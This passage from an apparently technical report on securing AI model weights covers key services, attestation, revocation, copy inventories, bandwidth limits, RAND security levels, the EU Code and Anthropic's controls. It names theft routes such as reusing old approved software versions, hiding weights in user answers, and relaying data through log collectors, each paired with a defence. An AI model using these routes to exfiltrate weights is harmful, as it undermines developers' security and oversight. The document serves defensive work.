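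That position is reasonable for an operator that trusts its data centre and uses confidential computing against remote attackers, but it is less reassuring for a developer that wants protection from the data centre's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels require protection against physical attacks, and these processors don't provide it without locked racks, surveillance and control over who opens a server.

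### Where to run the key service

A cloud provider's own key service is the easiest choice, and some of these services can check attestation reports themselves. But the provider then controls both the key service and the machines that hold the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider, or an attacker who took over the provider, could technically bypass the key-release policy and decrypt the model.

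A developer can instead run the service on its own machines, but it then has to protect the keys, secure the connection to every region and verify attestation reports correctly, all of which are difficult. A mistake in checking a signature could let an attacker's VM pass as an approved one.

The developer can also run the key service inside a confidential VM, so that its keys never leave protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this arrangement. The main difficulty is restarting the service, since some of these VMs have no protected permanent storage. If every copy shut down at once, the developer would need a carefully guarded backup to recover the keys.

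### Starting a thousand hosts at once

If a fault restarts the whole example fleet, 1,000 hosts request the key within a few minutes. Each host has eight accelerators, so the service has to check 1,000 processor reports and 8,000 accelerator reports. At an assumed rate of 50 hosts per second, this takes 20 seconds, which is short compared with the time needed to load the model.

Giving each file its own key can make this much worse. If the model has 200 files and each host makes a separate attested request for each one, the service receives 200,000 requests and needs about 67 minutes to handle them. The operator can avoid this by using one key to unwrap the others, or by having the service issue a short-lived token after the first check. Hosts should also wait a random time before retrying a failed request, or they may overload the service again as it recovers.

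Loading the weights can take longer than getting the key. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model in confidential mode with vLLM's usual loader. A modified loader that prepared several encrypted transfer channels in advance took 8.4 seconds at best. If each accelerator in the example fleet loaded its 125 GB share at these rates, a host would need more than nine minutes with the usual loader and about 17 seconds with the modified one.

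If the key service goes down, replicas that are already running keep working because they have the weights in memory, but new ones can't start. The example fleet replaces about four hosts an hour, so after a six-hour outage it would be 25 hosts short, or 2.5%. The operator can reduce the shortage by pausing replacements until the service returns.

An outage during a mass restart is far more serious, because no host can start. Each region should therefore have its own copies of the key service, and these should not depend on the hosts they unlock. For example, if the key service stores its settings in a database that needs a key from the same service, neither can start after a power failure. Verification also uses certificates and lists of revoked keys from the chip makers, so the operator should keep recent copies locally.

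Hosts can also cache the key. If a small program in the confidential VM keeps it in memory, a crashed engine can restart without a new request, and the key disappears when the VM stops. To avoid a new request after a reboot as well, the host can save the key to the drive, encrypted so that only the same approved software on the same processor can open it. But if a host can start without the service for 24 hours, a revocation can take that long to take effect. A cache in memory is the safer default, and an operator that needs hosts to reboot without the service can give saved keys a lifetime of a few hours.

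Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a host needs to decrypt the weights. This suits a model that starts a few times a month. The example fleet starts a new host every 14 minutes on average, so its key service would rarely be offline.

### Approving new software

Every update to the engine, its libraries or the operating system changes the measurement. If the operator installs an update before the key service has approved the new value, replicas with the new version can't get the key. A safe release takes these steps:

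1. A build system produces the new image and calculates its measurement.
2. A second system builds the image independently from the same source code and compares the result.
3. Someone other than the developer approves the measurement for a particular model.
4. The operator updates a few hosts, then the rest of the fleet.
5. The operator removes the old measurement when it no longer needs that version for a rollback.

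The second step protects against an attacker who has taken over the build system and added code that leaks the weights. It requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces an identical image. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including packaging. If that isn't possible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source code, which takes more work and gives less certainty.

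Operators can easily forget the last step, removing old measurements, because nothing stops working if they skip it. If the example fleet updates its engine every week and never removes old measurements, the service will accept 52 versions after a year. An attacker only has to find one with a known flaw, start it in a genuine confidential VM and break into it after it receives the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Giving each approval an automatic expiry date would prevent most old versions from staying approved, but someone would have to renew the approvals for versions still in use.

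Firmware updates need the same treatment. When a processor or accelerator maker fixes a security flaw, the operator has to update every host and then stop accepting the old firmware. If it stops accepting the old firmware first, hosts that haven't been updated can't restart.

### What revocation cannot undo

The operator can revoke access by disabling a workload identity, removing a measurement or taking a processor off the list. The key service then refuses the next request, but a host that already has the key keeps it, along with the plaintext weights in its memory.

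Suppose the operator discovers that a version of its engine has let attackers read the weights for two weeks. If 1,000 hosts are in service and 100 are replaced each day, up to 2,400 hosts have received the key. Removing the version's measurement stops new hosts from starting with that version. The operator still has to stop the 1,000 running replicas, and it can't recover anything attackers have already copied from any of the 2,400 hosts.

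Short-lived credentials don't revoke keys that a host already has. If a host's permission to request a key expires after ten minutes, a key it received in the ninth minute still works. An operator could require running replicas to renew their permission and shut down if the service refuses, but this works only if the attacker hasn't taken over the software that performs the shutdown. To stop a compromised host, the operator has to cut its network connection or power from outside, which may take longer than the 80 seconds the attacker needs to copy the model.

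Revocation is still worth doing quickly. It prevents a retired host from decrypting the files left on its drive, provided the host no longer has a copy of the key. It also stops a thief who has the encrypted files and a stolen credential but hasn't yet requested the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may keep encrypted weights for years, hoping to obtain the key later, so the operator should never restore a revoked permission just because the incident seems to be over.

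The key service's log shows which hosts received the key, when they received it, and what software version each was running, provided no one has bypassed the service. After a break-in, the operator can use the log to find the hosts it needs to stop and examine.

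## Limiting copies and outgoing traffic

An operator can't take back stolen weights the way it can revoke a key, but it can limit how many places hold the weights and how quickly data can leave those places. The example fleet needs 1,000 running copies to serve its users, but it doesn't need extra copies on research servers, on retired drives or in forgotten snapshots. The text the fleet sends to users takes up very little bandwidth.

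### Five security levels

RAND grades defences by the attackers they could probably stop. Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Where copies may be | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only the least capable | Mainly in the data centres of standard cloud providers | Selected groups of employees, with a log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Only on servers, never on laptops | Relevant employees, using hardware security keys |
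| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations | Interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Protected set-ups, physically separate from other systems | Special-purpose hardware at every outside connection, with a limit on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or devices that can't output the weights | No one works with the system alone |

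At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to other servers, as long as the company either blocks copies that break its rules or searches for them regularly. At SL3, researchers can't make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each duplication of the full weights, and their approval covers a fixed number of copies.

The example fleet loads the model on 100 new hosts a day, so an executive can't approve each one. The company could instead approve a limit, for example 1,050 running hosts, and have the key service refuse key requests that would exceed it.

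At SL3, RAND also allows at most 20 people to make copies, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on the weights with limited output. In the example fleet, 80 people could copy the weights on their own, four times RAND's limit. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

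A hardened interface can reduce the need for direct access to the weights. For ordinary inference, an interface that accepts only text and returns only tokens is enough. But RAND warns that an interface can be unsafe even if it never returns the whole model. For example, if a function returns one weight per call, an employee could call it repeatedly until they had all of them. Many existing tools for debugging and studying models give full access to the weights, so they would fail the SL3 requirements.

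Under SL4, a protected set-up can be a single device or a whole data centre, so a thousand serving hosts can still count as "a few locations". The example fleet could treat each of its four regions as one set-up and put the strictest controls at the region's boundary. Hosts inside a region could still exchange weights at full speed, but a thief who controlled one of them could do the same.

### A data centre for the highest level

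In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products. It suggested developing a device that would hold the whole model and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning, but it knew of none that existed. The device would be similar to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without revealing it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a data center designed for SL5 that operators could build with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects some of them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. The protocols for crossing between parts are formally verified, which means they are mathematically proven to behave as specified.

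A data diode lets weights enter quickly without opening an equally fast way out. A region in the example fleet could receive a 1 TB release in 80 seconds through an incoming diode, while a much slower link carried answers to users. The sending software has to add spare data for correcting errors, because the receiver can't request lost data. Weights could still leave through the slower link, so the program that checks its traffic has to be especially reliable.

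RAND recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. All three limits would cause problems for a commercial chatbot. The example fleet updates its engine every week and replaces 100 hosts a day, and each change would need the approval and physical access that the design is meant to restrict. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on proven components rather than experience with a finished building.

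### The EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can choose other ways to comply, and that the Commission will begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

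Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The chapter's chairs drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies. Its section on model weights includes these measures:

- "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored"
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in transit and in storage, with at least 256-bit security and the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the computer
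- weights "only decrypted for legitimate use to non-persistent memory"
- confidential computing with attested hardware, "as appropriate"
- limits on how much data an interface with access to the weights can output.

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change in its report to the EU's AI Office. An operator that keeps its wrapping keys in a central key management service may need to provide this justification, because the text specifies storing them on a chip.

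Unless the company has an adequate alternative, the memory-only measure rules out encrypted container layers, startup scripts that decrypt weights to a file, and unencrypted snapshots of running replicas.

The security commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it still covers a retired model while copies remain on old drives. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are publicly available. As open models improve, many retired models will eventually become exempt. The exemption may be sensible for public safety, but the company may still want to protect an exempt model for commercial reasons.

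If weights are stolen in a serious security breach, the code also requires the company to send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. A company without a good inventory might spend those days finding out which copies the thief could have reached.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4. Its May 2025 report on them lists four security measures that protect weights against non-state attackers: limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval, formal procedures for changing systems, and control over the software on employees' computers. Anthropic expected the first version of the safeguards to have flaws and planned to improve it.

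Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reports that Anthropic announced the limits on outgoing traffic on 22 May. In an extract from that announcement on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic explains that such limits make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. Anthropic did not claim that the limits were already low enough, but expected them to reach a point where "exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had broken deeply into its systems.

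In 2025, Anthropic also described confidential inference as something it "can use" as one part of protecting weights, which doesn't commit the company to running every Claude model this way. Its policy at the time defined the ASL-3 security standard as being "highly protected against non-state attackers", which leaves out the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, so its commitments may have changed since it introduced the controls.

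### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Sending one terabyte, or 8 million megabits, at 1 Mb/s takes about 93 days. A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that a model can still work well with its weights reduced to four bits each, and that part of a model might be dangerous on its own. It advises operators to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model's size.

| Outgoing limit | 1 TB | 100 GB |
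|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 400 KB per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last row is RAND's example for researchers who run their own code on the weights. RAND also suggests a monthly allowance of 1 GB per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, stealing the example fleet's model through one account would take 83 years, but all 50 together could extract 60% of it in a year. That exceeds RAND's suggested ceiling of 1% a year for total output, so an operator should limit the total as well as each account.

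Serving hosts need more outgoing capacity because they send responses to users. Suppose each host in the example fleet produces 2,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes of text per token. Each host then sends 64 kb/s, which adds up to 16 Mb/s per region and 64 Mb/s for the fleet. Some serving software sends many times as much data because it wraps every token in its own message, so the operator may have to change that behavior before setting a limit this low.

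If the operator limits each host's outgoing traffic to 128 kb/s, a thief who controls one host has 64 kb/s to spare and needs about four years to send out a terabyte. A thief who controls all 250 hosts in a region can send a different part from each and finish in 5.8 days, so the operator also needs an alarm on the region's total outgoing traffic. A service that returns images or video needs much higher limits, which would let a thief send data out faster.

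At SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit on total output, for example 5% of the model's size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB, enough for about 400 tokens per second around the clock. A single host in the example fleet would send 252 GB of answers a year, and a region would send 63 TB, so a busy commercial service couldn't stay within this limit. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

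Some of the experts RAND consulted considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The figures for the example fleet support the first view for text-only serving hosts, where a limit of twice the normal traffic still delays a thief for years. They support the second view for research hosts, because researchers often need to move large files.

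A thief could also hide weights inside answers to users, so that the data would stay within the limit and go to a permitted destination. RAND recommends watching for large amounts of output that isn't readable text, though a careful thief could encode the weights as ordinary words and send them more slowly.

### Transfers that miss the limit

A limit at the boundary doesn't slow transfers inside the network, so a thief on one host can still copy the model to another in 80 seconds. The thief can then look for a machine with a faster connection to the outside, such as a log collector, a backup server or a researcher's workstation. The October 2026 attack on Fireworks AI, for example, came through development machines.

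Limiting traffic from hosts does not stop copies that bypass a host's network connection, such as a snapshot shared with another cloud account, a download from the store with a stolen credential, or a drive that a technician removes. The operator also needs to block snapshot sharing and allow access to the store only from the fleet's own network.

Releases also need a fast connection between regions. The operator can give weight transfers a separate connection that reaches only the regional stores, or a one-way link into each region. If the limits on outgoing traffic instead had an exception that let any host send large files to another region, a thief could use the same route.

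A serving host normally has to contact only a few systems, such as the gateway that passes on users' requests, the key service and the log collector. Blocking every other destination is easier than calculating the perfect speed limit for outgoing traffic, and it makes any attempt to contact an unknown address suspicious. The operator should also limit the speed, because a thief may take over one of the permitted systems.

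### Building an inventory of copies

Operators can't limit copies they don't know about. RAND's table of security controls includes a central inventory of production models. RAND also recommends regular backups of the weights, which add copies. A backup of the master copy is usually enough, since the operator can recreate every cached copy from it.

For each copy, the inventory should list the model and version, format, location, encryption, owner and planned deletion date. Converted weights, container layers and snapshots need their own entries. The example fleet changes too quickly for people to maintain the list by hand. The operator can build it from existing records, each of which has gaps:

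| Record | Copies it reveals | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and store logs | Downloads from the master and regional stores | Transfers between hosts |
| Scheduler history | Copies on hosts that have run the model | Build machines, research servers and backups |
| Key service log | Copies on hosts that received the key | Plaintext copied from another machine |
| Cloud provider's list of disks and snapshots | Volumes that outlived their hosts | Drives in the operator's own servers |
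| Purchase and disposal records | Drives in storage or sent for repair | Rented drives |

A drive scan can find copies that are missing from all of these records. The operator can search for the model's contents, since searching for file names is unreliable. The operator first calculates an 8-byte fingerprint for every 4 KB block of the model, which gives about 244 million fingerprints that take up 2 GB. The scanner then reads random blocks from a drive and compares their fingerprints with the list.

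This is much faster than reading the whole drive. If a 1 TB model is on a 12 TB drive, one block in 12 belongs to it. The chance that 100 random blocks include at least one is:

1 − (11/12)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

Reading 100 random blocks would find a 10 GB fragment only about 8% of the time, but reading 5,000 would find it 98% of the time and take only a few seconds on a flash drive. Random reads can also find deleted files that the drive hasn't yet cleared.

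The scanner finds only data that matches the fingerprints on its list. Compression, encryption or conversion to another format changes every block, so the operator needs separate fingerprints for each form of the weights it uses. A thief can avoid detection by encrypting a stolen copy. The scanner also needs root access to every drive, which makes it another program that can read the weights. It should send only its results to the central system, and the operator should restrict its other connections.

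### Checking the inventory

If the weights are encrypted, the operator can compare the key service's log with the scheduler's records. The example fleet should have about 100 key requests a day for new hosts, plus some for restarts. A request without a matching replica start could come from a thief or from an engineer testing a replica. A replica that starts without a request may be using a cached key or a plaintext copy that the inventory doesn't list. The operator has to investigate both kinds of mismatch.

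The same comparison works for retired hosts. Each host that received the key should later have a record of its drive being cleared. If a host has no such record, the operator should keep it in the inventory even after the scheduler has removed it.

The operator can also test the whole process with a harmless file. It generates a terabyte of random numbers, packages them like a real model and sends them through the normal release system. After some hosts have loaded the file, the operator retires it and waits for the deletion deadline. A scan of drives, snapshots, backups and mirrors should then find no copies. Every block of random data is unique, so even a small fragment identifies the test file. Using a different file in each region also shows which region a forgotten copy came from.

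Finding no copies in a small sample of retired hosts is weak evidence that the rest are clean. If the operator checks 50 hosts and finds none, up to 6% of all retired hosts could still hold a copy, at the 95% confidence level. In the example fleet, that could be six drives a day. Checking 1,000 hosts and finding none would lower the upper limit to about 0.3%.

The operator can also use the test file to check outgoing limits. At SL4, RAND recommends having software inside the protected set-up continually try to copy itself to an internet address. The operator can similarly try to send out the test file and see how much leaves before someone responds. These tests should include slow transfers and indirect routes, such as sending the file through a log collector.

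RAND suggests leaving a fake model as a honeypot on a poorly protected server that no employee has a reason to use, so that any access triggers an alert. It also says that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. A thief who already controls a serving host doesn't need to look for another copy, so a honeypot is more likely to catch someone exploring the network.

### Three designs for the example fleet

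The operator could run the example fleet in three ways. In the simplest, all hosts share a credential and store plaintext weights on their drives. In the second, the developer encrypts the weights before upload, and hosts get the key using a workload identity specific to their model and region. The most protected design also requires attestation and keeps plaintext weights only in the protected memory of confidential VMs and accelerators.

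The table assumes that the operator clears each cache two weeks after a host retires and that hosts never save a plaintext key. Under these assumptions, there are 2,405 lasting copies: the master copy, four regional copies, 1,000 on serving hosts and 1,400 on retired hosts. This count excludes container layers, snapshots and backups.

| | Shared credential, plaintext caches | Encrypted files, keys by identity | Encrypted files, attested keys |
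|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | Anyone with the credential, root on a host or an uncleared drive | Anyone with root on a serving host, or with the files and a stolen identity | The approved serving program and anyone who takes it over |
| Lasting copies in plaintext | 2,405 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting copies in encrypted form | 0 | 2,405 | 2,405 |
| Cold-start cost | No extra work | Almost none during a download, or about 4.5 seconds on 16 cores from a local drive | The same decryption, plus a slower transfer to the accelerators: about 17 seconds with a tuned loader, over nine minutes with the usual one |
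| Remaining weaknesses | One credential opens all 20 models, and every retired drive needs clearing | Stolen identities, host administrators, memory dumps, changes to the key policy | Flaws in approved software, changes to the key policy, physical attacks, outages of the key service |

The middle design gives the most protection for the overhead it adds. It removes every lasting plaintext copy, and the extra processing is negligible for a fleet of this size. It depends on the operator finding every script, crash handler or snapshot tool that writes plaintext back to a drive, and the test file can help find them.

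Attestation mainly protects against people who control the host but not the serving program. This is very useful on rented machines, or if many employees have root access. An operator that owns its data centres and has few administrators gains less, and would still need more hosts to make up for the slowdown.

None of the three designs stops a thief who controls the serving program, because inference needs fully decrypted weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. Limits on each host's outgoing traffic protect better against that thief than attestation does. An operator that has already encrypted its files should therefore set those limits first, since they need no new accelerators and don't slow the model down.
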